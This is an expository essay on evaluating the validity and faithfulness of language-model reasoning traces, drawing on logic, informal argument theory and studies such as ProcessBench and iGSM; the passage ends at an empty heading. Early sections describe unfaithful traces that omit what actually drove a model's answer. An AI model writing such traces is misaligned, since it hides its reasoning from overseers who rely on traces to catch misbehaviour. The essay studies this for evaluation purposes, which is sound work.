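# Scoring the validity of language-model reasoning traces against general criteria of inference

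## Reasoning traces and what it means to test them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between receiving a question and stating its answer. Traces read much like a person working out a problem on paper, and people treat them that way. Developers read them to find where a model went wrong, and safety researchers search them for signs of misbehaviour. A trace can contain faulty reasoning even when the answer is right, so since about 2022 researchers have been developing ways to grade the trace itself.

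### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer text. This process produces both the trace and the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that each computation differs from the previous one only by the token added to the context. Once the model has written "Pip is a bird", those words are part of the input for every later token.

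Writing out intermediate steps raises accuracy partly because it lets the model use more passes on a harder problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues from results in complexity theory that a single pass has a fixed depth, while some problems need more steps as they get larger. This explains what a trace could be for, but not whether a particular trace serves that purpose. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve performance but consider the reasons unclear.

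In 2022, users got reasoning traces by asking for them, for instance with "Let's think step by step". Newer models learn to write them in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to train them. The model R1-Zero had to put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked blocks, and a program gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for following this format. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for staying in one language, because R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese. This made the traces easier to read, but the added reward did not depend on whether one step followed from another.

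Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the record of such a run into query, trace and answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents that come with the question. Suppose it contains these four premises:

- Every wren is a bird.
- Every bird has feathers.
- Pip is a wren.
- Pip lives in Cork.

The question is whether Pip has feathers. The model writes the trace "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" and then the answer "yes". Each "so" introduces a new conclusion. "Pip is a bird" is the conclusion of the first step and a premise of the second. Neither step uses the premise about Cork.

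Real traces are longer and messier. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split 1,260 of them into units of a sentence or less, and QwQ-32B averaged about 456 units per AIME problem. In many units the model plans, expresses doubt or checks earlier work, and it often abandons a line of attack. Across the three reasoning models studied, 79.6% of the erroneous steps never connected to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. So a trace can contain a wrong step and still give a good argument for its answer. The exact shares are uncertain because language models both judged the steps and drew the links between them. On hand-labelled traces, the model that drew the links scored 0.65 out of 1.

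Outsiders often cannot get the raw trace. DeepSeek publishes R1's traces in full, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep theirs private, according to the 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. The chain of thought that OpenAI released for a celebrated geometry proof was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so anyone grading it would be grading the rewrite rather than the original trace.

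Kambhampati and colleagues prefer "derivational trace" to "reasoning trace", which they say assumes what needs to be shown, that the text records reasoning. The warning is fair, but one can use "reasoning trace" as a label for a stretch of text without believing that the text records anything like thought. Their own central question, whether the prompt and the intermediate text lead logically to the solution, is a question about validity.

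### Four properties that come apart

People first check whether the answer is correct. For Pip, "yes" is correct, and it would still be correct if the model had guessed.

According to the standard definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Pip trace is valid. So is the encyclopedia's argument that all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices, even though its premises are false. Some reasonable arguments are not valid. For example, seeing a thousand white swans supports the claim that the next will be white but doesn't guarantee it.

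Validity does not depend on whether the premises are true. If Pip turns out to be a bat, the trace is still valid, but one of its premises is false and so is its conclusion. Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true, and a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. Many test problems, however, stipulate their premises and base the answer key on them, so "yes" would still be marked correct even if Pip were a bat.

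A trace is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on in reaching its answer. Imagine a model that says "yes" to nearly every question about whether an animal has some feature, and then writes the Pip trace because explanations usually look like that. The answer is correct, the steps are valid, the premises are true, and the trace is unfaithful. Nobody could tell from reading it, and studies of real models have found influences on the answer that the trace leaves out. (Some authors call a text faithful when it agrees with the query and the earlier steps, which Lee and Hockenmaier list as a separate and more common usage.)

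Now suppose the model writes "Pip lives in Cork, so Pip has feathers" and answers "yes". The answer is right and the premise is true, but the step is invalid. A cat that lives in Cork is a counterexample, because it has no feathers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes two ways to give a counterexample. One is to find a circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The other is to find another argument of the same form whose premises are clearly true and whose conclusion is clearly false.

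A grader who only checks whether each statement follows from the problem as a whole could miss this and accept the Cork trace, because the four premises together do entail that Pip has feathers. Lee and Hockenmaier's scheme is almost this lenient. It counts a statement that skips a step as valid if a reader could eventually deduce it from the query and the earlier steps, and it treats the gap as a fault of "coherence" instead. To reject the Cork trace, a grader has to apply the stricter rule that a step must follow from the premises the trace draws it from.

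### Why answer accuracy is not enough

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early attempt to measure the problem. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each trace for problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper's "trace error rate" is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step. It excludes wrong answers because bad traces are harder to filter out when the final answer is right.

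Two of their models had almost the same error rate on final answers. One, trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, got 23.5% of problems wrong. The other, trained to imitate human-written solutions, got 22.3% wrong. But the annotators found trace errors in 19.8% of the first model's solutions with correct answers and 11.4% of the second's. These rates are rough. The first would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough. Still, comparing only the models' answers would have given no reason to look for a difference in their traces.

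Harder problems made the gap much larger. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected solutions from twelve open models of the Qwen and LLaMA families, and experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the experts found errors in 259 of the 500 solutions with correct final answers, or 51.8%. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench, 18.8% on MATH competition problems, and 3.5% on GSM8K.

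Lee and Hockenmaier cite the 51.8% as a rate of invalid traces, which is a little too strong. The experts also counted misunderstood concepts and missing justifications as errors, and a solution that rests on a false premise can still be valid at every step. Nor is the figure the failure rate of any one system, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions when annotators could not agree on them, and chose the sample to avoid relying on the weakest or strongest models. The systems date from 2024, but the pattern has persisted. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found invalid traces behind 31.6% of correct answers on their hardest synthetic problems. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports about one defect per correctly answered AIME problem for a recent model, though few of these were fatal.

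Accuracy also hides differences between models. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) reports that some models within 0.7% of each other in accuracy differ by up to 18.8 points in reasoning score. That score depends on how confident a model is in its good and bad traces, so the gap does not reflect reasoning quality alone.

Nwadike and colleagues base a general argument on the weakness of accuracy as evidence of reasoning. A model can get an answer right by recalling a memorised text or by association. For example, when asked where someone would go to be "where the people were", it can pick "populated areas" without working anything out. It can also search through intermediate steps until it finds a connection, which is what they mean by reasoning. A correct answer gets the same score in every case. If the test questions have leaked into the training data, even a problem meant to require search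 may require only recall.

They conclude that evaluators should grade the trace, and should judge validity and faithfulness separately because neither determines the other. The Cork trace could be faithful, if the model really did rely on Cork, while the original Pip trace might have played no part in producing the answer. They hold that validity supports claims about reasoning ability more directly than faithfulness does. Their notion of validity is broader than the logician's, since it requires steps to be correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. A number copied wrongly from the question would presumably fail their standard, whereas a logician would call it a false premise.

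They sort published claims by the evidence behind them. At the lowest level, a paper reports only accuracy. At the next level, it shows traces without testing them, which they consider weak evidence. At the highest level, it checks the steps and reports the results, for example as the average share of steps that pass or the share of traces in which every step passes. A ten-step trace with one bad step scores 0.9 on the first measure and 0 on the second. To test faithfulness, they propose altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

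One objection to grading traces is that they may be unfaithful, in which case the grades tell us little about the model. Nwadike and colleagues reply that evaluators need not assume faithfulness from the start and should treat it as something to measure and improve. This seems right for assessing the written argument, since one can judge an argument without knowing where it came from. The reply is less convincing for claims about the model's ability because, as Puduppully and colleagues note, an invalid trace does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

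### The parts of a failure test

To judge a trace's validity without looking at the answer, a tester has to say in advance what would count against it. In a failure test, the tester does this by specifying what to inspect or change, what to expect from a sound trace, which result counts as failure, and which control cases to run. Here are two such tests for Pip.

| Part | Inspecting a step | Changing a premise |
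|---|---|---|
| What the tester inspects or changes | "Pip lives in Cork, so Pip has feathers" | "Every bird has feathers" becomes "No bird has feathers" |
| What a sound trace would do | Leave no case where the premise is true and the conclusion false | Conclude that Pip has no feathers |
| What counts as failure | One such case, such as a cat in Cork | Still concluding that Pip has feathers |
| Control case | The toaster argument, which is absurd but valid and should pass | "Cork" becomes "Galway", and the conclusion should stay the same |

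The pattern comes from software engineering. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought it to language models in *Beyond Accuracy* with a method called CheckList, arguing that accuracy on held-out examples often overestimates performance. In one of their studies, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment-analysis model used CheckList and found new bugs, even though it had already tested the model extensively. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises the method's three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, as with Galway. A directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the output in a particular direction, as with the featherless birds.

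A test without controls can reward the wrong behaviour. A model that reverses its answer whenever anything in the query changes would pass the featherless-bird test, and only the Galway case would reveal the problem. Tests of graders, the people, programs or models that judge traces, need controls too. A grader that calls everything invalid will catch every invalid trace, so testers need both its detection rate (the share of invalid traces it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of valid traces it flags). Zheng and colleagues similarly combine a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions, *a*, with its accuracy on flawless ones, *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A grader that finds fault with everything gets *b* = 0 and scores zero overall.

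Even with good controls, failing a test is stronger evidence about validity than passing one. A single counterexample, such as a cat in Cork, proves the step invalid. If the tester finds no counterexample, one may still exist unless the tester can check every possible case or prove that the conclusion follows. For the original Pip trace, that proof takes two steps. Traces in ordinary English rarely allow a mechanical check, so passing a test usually makes validity more likely without establishing it.

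## Criteria that apply whatever the subject matter

A criterion of good inference is content-neutral if a grader can ask the same question about a step whatever the step is about, and the verdict does not depend on whether the conclusion is believable or welcome. With such criteria, a grader can check the Pip trace, which is about a bird, in the same way as the toaster argument, which is about nothing real. Testing traces on every subject requires criteria of this kind.

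The definition doesn't specify how much a grader must know about the subject to apply a criterion. Someone who has never heard of wrens can check whether a step about them is formally valid. Most other criteria are also the same in every subject, but applying them takes some knowledge of the subject.

### Validity by form

A step is formally valid if it has no counterexample of the same form. To look for one, an evaluator keeps the logical words, such as "every", "not", "or" and "if", and replaces the other words consistently. John Buridan, a fourteenth-century logician, defined formal validity this way. MacFarlane's *Abelard's Argument for Formality* explains Buridan's definition with the inference "A man runs, therefore an animal runs". The inference is good, but replacing "man" with "horse" and "animal" with "wood" gives "A horse runs, therefore wood runs". Buridan would call the original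 a material consequence, because it holds only for certain words.

The first step of the Pip trace has the same weakness when read alone, because "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird" has the same form as "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a fish". Once the grader adds "Every wren is a bird" from the query, no replacement of terms can make the premises true and the conclusion false. Whether a step is formally valid therefore depends on which premises the grader counts as part of it.

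Testing an inference by replacing its words can give a different result from testing it by imagining circumstances. MacFarlane (2000), in *What Does It Mean to Say That Logic Is Formal?*, discusses the inference from "The ball is red" to "The ball is coloured". Nobody can describe a red ball that has no colour, so imagining circumstances turns up no counterexample. But replacing "coloured" with "square" gives "The ball is red, so the ball is square", which has the same form and is plainly bad. Logicians usually don't call the inference about colour logically valid, though few teachers would mark it wrong.

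MacFarlane traces such disagreements to three senses of the word "formal". Logic may be called formal because it supplies norms for all thinking, because it does not depend on which particular objects an argument is about, or because it does not depend on meaning. He argues that these senses are linked in Kant's philosophy but separate outside it. The replacement test fits the third sense. Content-neutrality, as defined here, is closer to the first, and a criterion can be content-neutral and still depend on what words mean.

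### Standards for arguments that are not formally valid

Many reasonable arguments fail the formal test, such as concluding from a thousand white swans that the next swan will be white. In the 1970s philosophers began to develop informal logic to assess them. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, in *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), asked whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they are sufficient for it. Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* (1985) uses nearly the same conditions under the names acceptability, relevance and good grounds.

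The swan argument does well on all three criteria if someone reliable counted the swans. The same thousand swans are not sufficient support for "Every swan is white". A grader can ask about sufficiency whatever the subject, but to answer here, the grader has to know something about how much birds of one kind can vary. The toaster argument, by contrast, has premises that are sufficient but not acceptable.

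In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the data offered for it, and a warrant that justifies inferring the claim from the data. In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin thought that arguments in every field have these parts but that each field has its own standards for a good warrant. In some schemes for scoring traces, the scorer looks for these parts.

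Karl Popper's falsifiability criterion applies to claims. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. He wanted to separate empirical science from everything else, and he did not offer the criterion as a test of inference. No observation could contradict a theorem in arithmetic, but that is not a flaw in the theorem. Anyone who applies the criterion to reasoning traces therefore has to adapt it, for instance by asking which calculation result or finding would show that a claim is wrong.

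Researchers who grade traces mostly use other terms. Lee and Hockenmaier sort their criteria into four groups:

- Groundedness: the step agrees with the query.
- Validity: the step contains no error, given the steps before it.
- Coherence: the earlier steps supply what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has said where 42 came from.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct answer.

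The same mistake can fall into different groups depending on its context. For example, a step that puts Albert Einstein's death in 1965 is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, but invalid if, according to earlier steps, he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

The four groups only partly match the philosophers' standards. Groundedness is a narrow kind of acceptability, since a false premise passes if the query states it. Validity has several meanings in the research that Lee and Hockenmaier survey. Some methods require that the earlier steps entail the new one, some require correct calculation, and some require only that the new step not contradict the earlier ones. The Cork trace would pass this last test, because living in Cork does not contradict having feathers. None of the four groups corresponds to falsifiability.

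Utility can differ from relevance, although the survey classifies complaints about irrelevant steps under utility. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, a step has utility if it belongs to a correct solution. Other methods estimate the probability of reaching the right answer from a given step. Both approaches need the right answer as a reference. An invalid step that happens to lead to that answer has high utility, while a highly relevant reason for a wrong conclusion has little. Utility is therefore not content-neutral, because a step's score depends on which conclusion the answer key lists as correct.

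### From criteria to tests

The table sets out failure tests for the criteria that later sections examine.

| Criterion | What the tester varies | What should happen | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps follow | The imagined case, keeping the step's premises true | The conclusion is true in every case | One case has true premises and a false conclusion |
| Conclusions depend on premises | One premise at a time | The conclusion changes with a premise it depends on and ignores an unrelated one | The conclusion stays when it should change, or changes when it should stay |
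| Claims can be refuted | The evidence that might turn up | Some possible finding counts against the claim | The claim fits every finding |
| Reasons are relevant | A stated reason, removed or replaced | The conclusion loses some support | The conclusion has as much support as before |
| Presentation is not taken for validity | Wording, length, confidence or formatting | The grader's verdict stays the same | The verdict changes although the argument has not |

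### The objection that good inference depends on content

Some philosophers deny that good reasoning is mainly a matter of form. Applied to the grading of traces, their objection runs as follows:

1. A content-neutral test of validity passes a step only if the form of the step guarantees the conclusion.
2. Many good steps get their force from what their words mean or from facts about the subject, and their form guarantees nothing.
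3. Some good steps stop being good when new information arrives, which never happens to a formally valid step.
4. So a content-neutral test fails many good steps, and a low score does not show that the reasoning was bad.

The second premise goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, who argued in the 1950s that "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" is a good inference as it stands. Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of material inference. The Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) sets out a recent version by Ulf Hlobil and Brandom. For example, someone who knows that California lies west of New York can infer that New York lies east of California, simply because of what "west" and "east" mean. On this view, people could tell good reasons from bad before they had any logic, and words like "if" and "not" let them state which inferences they accept.

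For the third premise, suppose someone says "It's a cat, so it has four legs" and then learns that the cat has lost a leg. They should withdraw the conclusion, although the premise is still true. Philosophers call this kind of inference defeasible. A new premise can't invalidate a formally valid argument, because whenever the old premises and the new one are all true, the old ones are true, and so the conclusion is too.

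The objection's first premise is the weak one. It describes formal validity correctly, but relevance and sufficiency also apply whatever the subject matter, and neither requires an argument's form to guarantee its conclusion. The objection therefore applies only to graders who check entailment alone.

### How far missing premises can help

Defenders of formal checking traditionally reply to the second premise that the inference is incomplete and that the grader should write in the premise the speaker left out. MacFarlane considers the step from "This substance turns litmus paper red" to "This substance is an acid". Adding "Any substance that turns litmus paper red is an acid" makes the step formally valid. A chemist must then judge whether the added premise is true.

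MacFarlane objects that the conclusion already followed in the ordinary sense of "follows", and that it would be ridiculous to bring a logician into court to dispute the chemist's testimony. Anyone who denies that the conclusion followed is using a technical sense of the word and still has to explain it. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to say what logic is, but it matters less to a grader, who can state the technical sense in advance and apply it to every trace.

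Deciding which premises to allow is harder for a grader. Adding "If Pip lives in Cork, Pip has feathers" makes the Cork trace valid, and a similar premise can make any step valid. Checking that the added premise is true does not solve the problem, because elementary logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its second half is true, and Pip does have feathers. The grader has to require a more general premise, like Toulmin's warrant. "Everything that lives in Cork has feathers" is false, since the cat in Cork has none. The corresponding premise about litmus paper is true, at least in school chemistry.

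The cat that lost a leg makes the general premise "All cats have four legs" false. "All cats that have not lost a leg have four" allows for the accident but not for a cat born with three, and it needs the further premise that this cat has lost none, which the speaker never checked. Topos Institute argues that people who accept only logical validity will keep finding that they have suppressed another premise. "Cats usually have four legs, so this one probably does" states the reasoning more fairly, but to judge that step the grader has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, which can't be tested by replacing words.

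A different problem arises when a valid form leads to a conclusion that background knowledge rules out. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) adapts an example from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. The premises are "Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden" and "Anne is not in Sweden", and the conclusion is "Anne is in Stockholm". The argument has the valid form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", and people would accept it if the country were Germany. But people who know that Stockholm is in Sweden usually reject the conclusion.

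Adding the missing premise, "Stockholm is in Sweden", makes the premises contradict each other. The argument is then valid, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a grader who checks only validity would pass the step. A sensible reader would say that one of the premises must be wrong. The grader also needs to check that the premises can all be true together.

Chan and colleagues built 12,800 problems like Anne's and paired each with a harmless version that names a different country or category. A model got credit for a pair only if it rejected the conclusion in the contradictory version and accepted it in the harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.25. The best of seven models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 0.61. Gemma-2-27B accepted every harmless conclusion but scored 0.07 on pairs because it also accepted nearly all the contradictory ones. Chan and colleagues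 take this as a sign that models apply logical rules too rigidly. But one of their five wordings uses the word "entail", and in the logician's sense the premises of the contradictory version do entail its conclusion, so the scores partly reflect which sense of "follow" a model adopts.

The objection limits what a purely formal check can measure. Such a check handles general facts that can be stated as premises, but it misjudges defaults like the cat's legs and misses contradictions like Anne's. Graders can cover those cases by asking about sufficiency and consistency. These questions are the same in every subject, although answering them takes knowledge of the subject.

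### Models as judges of validity

A grader can apply a neutral criterion in a biased way. Language models do much of the grading, so researchers have studied whether the models' judgments of validity depend on what an argument is about.

Psychologists had already found such content effects in people. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted about 90% of arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. In 2022, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tried the same kind of problem on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*). They kept the logical form of each syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion) and filled it with believable statements, unbelievable ones or nonsense words. Chinchilla mostly answered "valid" when the conclusion was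 believable or nonsensical and "invalid" when it was unbelievable. Validity had a much smaller effect on its answers.

Dasgupta and colleagues also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose 3 instead of 7. They do far better when the same problem is about checking the ages of people drinking alcohol. Chinchilla did no better than chance with arbitrary or nonsense rules and well above chance with realistic ones.

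The believability of a conclusion biased Chinchilla when it had to judge a finished argument, which is what graders of traces do. When it instead had to pick the valid conclusion from all the possible ones, believability made little difference, and it was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

Later work put a number on the effect. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms and compared a model's accuracy on four groups:

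CE = ½[(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)]

*a* and *b* are the model's accuracy on valid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions, and *c* and *d* are its accuracy on invalid arguments with implausible and plausible conclusions. A content effect (CE) of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that plausibility alone determines the model's answers. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, scored 100%, 60.9%, 98.0% and 67.5%, in that order. The differences within the two pairs are 39.1 and 30.5 points, which average to a content effect of 0.348.

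When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to write long traces, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014. This is good evidence that a model grader should reason before it gives a verdict, at least on syllogisms.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity that preceded "valid" verdicts and subtracted the average for "invalid" ones to get a direction for validity. They derived a direction for plausibility in the same way, from statements that the model judged true or false. In the two models they examined most closely, the two directions had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 would mean identical. The validity direction's similarity to directions for harmlessness or word categories was never above 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activity could flip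 its verdicts on validity. Written reasoning reduced the bias in the verdicts but left the two directions about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested inferences about obligation and permission and found that written reasoning often made little difference or lowered accuracy. It also found content effects. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o judged 94.0% of single-premise inferences correctly when the content agreed with common sense and 72.3% when it did not. The paper reports the opposite pattern for Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, which scored 88.0% when the content went against common sense and 75.9% when it agreed. These two figures appear to be swapped, because only in the reverse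 order do they correspond to whole numbers of problems and fit Phi-4's overall accuracy of 82.5%. Phi-4 would then show the same bias as the other models.

One of their examples also shows how hard it is to keep content out of an answer key. In the key, "You must take care of your health" entails "You can choose to take care of your health", because whatever is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o answered that it does not, on the ground that "can choose to" suggests an option, and most English speakers would probably agree.

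In 2026 content effects became the subject of a research competition. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is their own version of the content effect, so only an unbiased system kept its full accuracy. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the basic task with a system that reduces each syllogism to its form, partly with a language model's help, and looks the form up in a list of the 24 that are classically valid. The model therefore never judges validity itself. No such list exists for the steps of an ordinary trace.

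Political content can affect verdicts too. In *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, Gubelmann and Karray (2025) gave 16 model configurations arguments for preferring one politician to another. In the formal arguments, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions differed only in the names of the politicians and parties. To calculate the bias score, they subtract the number of valid arguments a model rejects from the number of invalid ones it accepts for each side, then compare the two results. Suppose a model judges 1,000 arguments for each side. It wrongly accepts 100 and wrongly rejects 30 for the right, and wrongly accepts 150 and wrongly rejects 45 for the left. The score is (70 − 105)/1,000, or −3.5%, a small advantage for the left.

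In English, the average bias was −6% with no worked examples and −4% with 32. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, showed almost no bias. The German results, on Swiss politics, had no clear direction. When Gubelmann and Karray replaced the politicians with chess and poker players, the models favoured chess by 7% with no worked examples, but this preference almost disappeared with 32.

Adding an irrelevant sentence impaired the models' judgments of validity much more than political content did. After Gubelmann and Karray added "the sun rises every day" to valid arguments, models recognised only about 20% of them as valid without worked examples, and about 60% with 32 examples. Some theorists of informal logic would count an irrelevant premise against an everyday argument. That would not justify rejecting the formally valid arguments, because an extra premise cannot make them invalid, yet the models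 did about as badly on those.

The order of the premises should not affect validity. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, using the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, which treats reasoning as answering questions. According to the theory, people hold several possible answers in mind and drop those that seem to fit new information less well, sometimes too early. For example, one premise says that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Another says that Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally has the king. But the king brings the first possibility to mind, and in an earlier experiment 60% of people said that Mary's ace did follow.

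Richardson and colleagues used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, then asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct, and individual models ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%. These figures are a poor measure of reasoning in general, because the problems were designed to induce fallacies and any consequence of the premises, however trivial, counted as correct. Accuracy did not correlate with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers. But a larger share of the higher-rated models' errors were ones the theory predicts people will make (a correlation of 0.36). The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

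Richardson and colleagues then presented the same premises in reverse order. Depending on the model, this replaced between 20% and 88% of the fallacies with correct answers, and the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. The figure was 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4.5. These models were drawing conclusions rather than grading them, but the same test works on a grader. If a grader accepts a step with the premises in one order and rejects it in the other, a tester knows that one of the verdicts is wrong, even without knowing which one.

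## Checking by machine whether each step follows

A program can check a step exactly only if it can identify the step's claim and the premises it uses. Ordinary English often leaves both unclear. One way to avoid this is to use problems whose solutions have a fixed format. Tian Ye and colleagues built iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school mathematics problems of this kind. Puduppully and colleagues used it to find that 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces, as mentioned earlier.

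### The manatee problem

One iGSM problem has these premises:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16. The correct trace defines one quantity at a time and gives each a one-letter name.

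| Quantity | Name | Calculation | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 | none |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 | w |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 | A |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 16 | Q, w |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 14 | A, m |

The last column describes the problem's dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. No premise mentions the last two quantities, so a solver has to work out that a manatee's organs are its glands plus its ilea. The information about walruses doesn't affect the answer.

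Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can compare a model's trace with it. The program checks four things:

1. The trace defines every name before using it.
2. Each definition uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

A trace that passes all four counts as valid. The program compares the final answer with the true one separately.

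Suppose a model writes m = A + w instead of m = Q + w. A and Q are both 21, so the result is still 16 and the arithmetic is right. But A is the number of manatees in a marsh and w is the number of ilea in a manatee, so adding them is not a valid way to count a manatee's organs. The second check compares the names of the inputs, not their values, so it rejects the step.

This rule is stricter than logical entailment. The first premise makes Q equal to A, so m = A + w follows from the problem. The premises determine every value, so a program that only checked whether each line follows from the problem as a whole would pass any line with the right number in it, just as it would pass the Cork trace. Comparing inputs prevents this, but it also rejects a model that deliberately used the equality of Q and A as a shortcut.

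The checker also misses some errors, because it ignores which operation combines two quantities. A trace with m = Q × w would pass all four checks and lead to the answer 3. Puduppully and colleagues give a real case, in which a zoo enclosure holds 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none and 1 lizard with 8. The total is 20. The model multiplied the crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the lizard by the crocodiles' bones, and got 22. The trace passed because it used the right six inputs. On problems of 15 or 20 operations, almost all the traces that passed but had wrong answers contained this kind of mistake. Comparing answers exposes such mistakes unless the wrong operation happens to give the correct answer.

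### Longer problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with 124 million parameters, on problems that take up to 15 operations (the manatee problem takes five). Every training trace was valid and computed only what the question needed. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, including lengths beyond the training range.

| Operations | Answer correct | Answer correct and trace valid | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of those traces that pass the surface checks |
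|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

At 15 operations, a correct answer almost guaranteed a valid trace, but at 23 operations, 68.4% of correct answers came with one. The last column covers traces that are well formed, define their names and get the arithmetic right, and that fail only when checked against the problem.

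Training for twice as long made little difference. A model from a second run of the same recipe solved only 47.3% of the 23-operation problems, but 68% of its correct answers again had valid traces.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The program could not parse 352 of the traces, sometimes because of what looks like a slip, such as a capital U where the trace had defined a small u. In 234, a step used a wrong input, or combined wrong inputs, but still had the right value. In 119, a wrong value disappeared when a later step multiplied it by zero. In 20, a wrong value reached the answer but cancelled out, and in four, the trace never used the wrong value again. The remaining 21 had other faults.

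Zeros are unusually common in iGSM, where about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. In ordinary word problems, more of these errors would make the answer wrong, so the 31.6% is a poor guide to how often other models reach correct answers through invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from small synthetic models to frontier systems. The trend is better evidence, because the model and format stayed the same while the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from almost zero to nearly a third on problems longer than those in training.

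### Training on damaged traces

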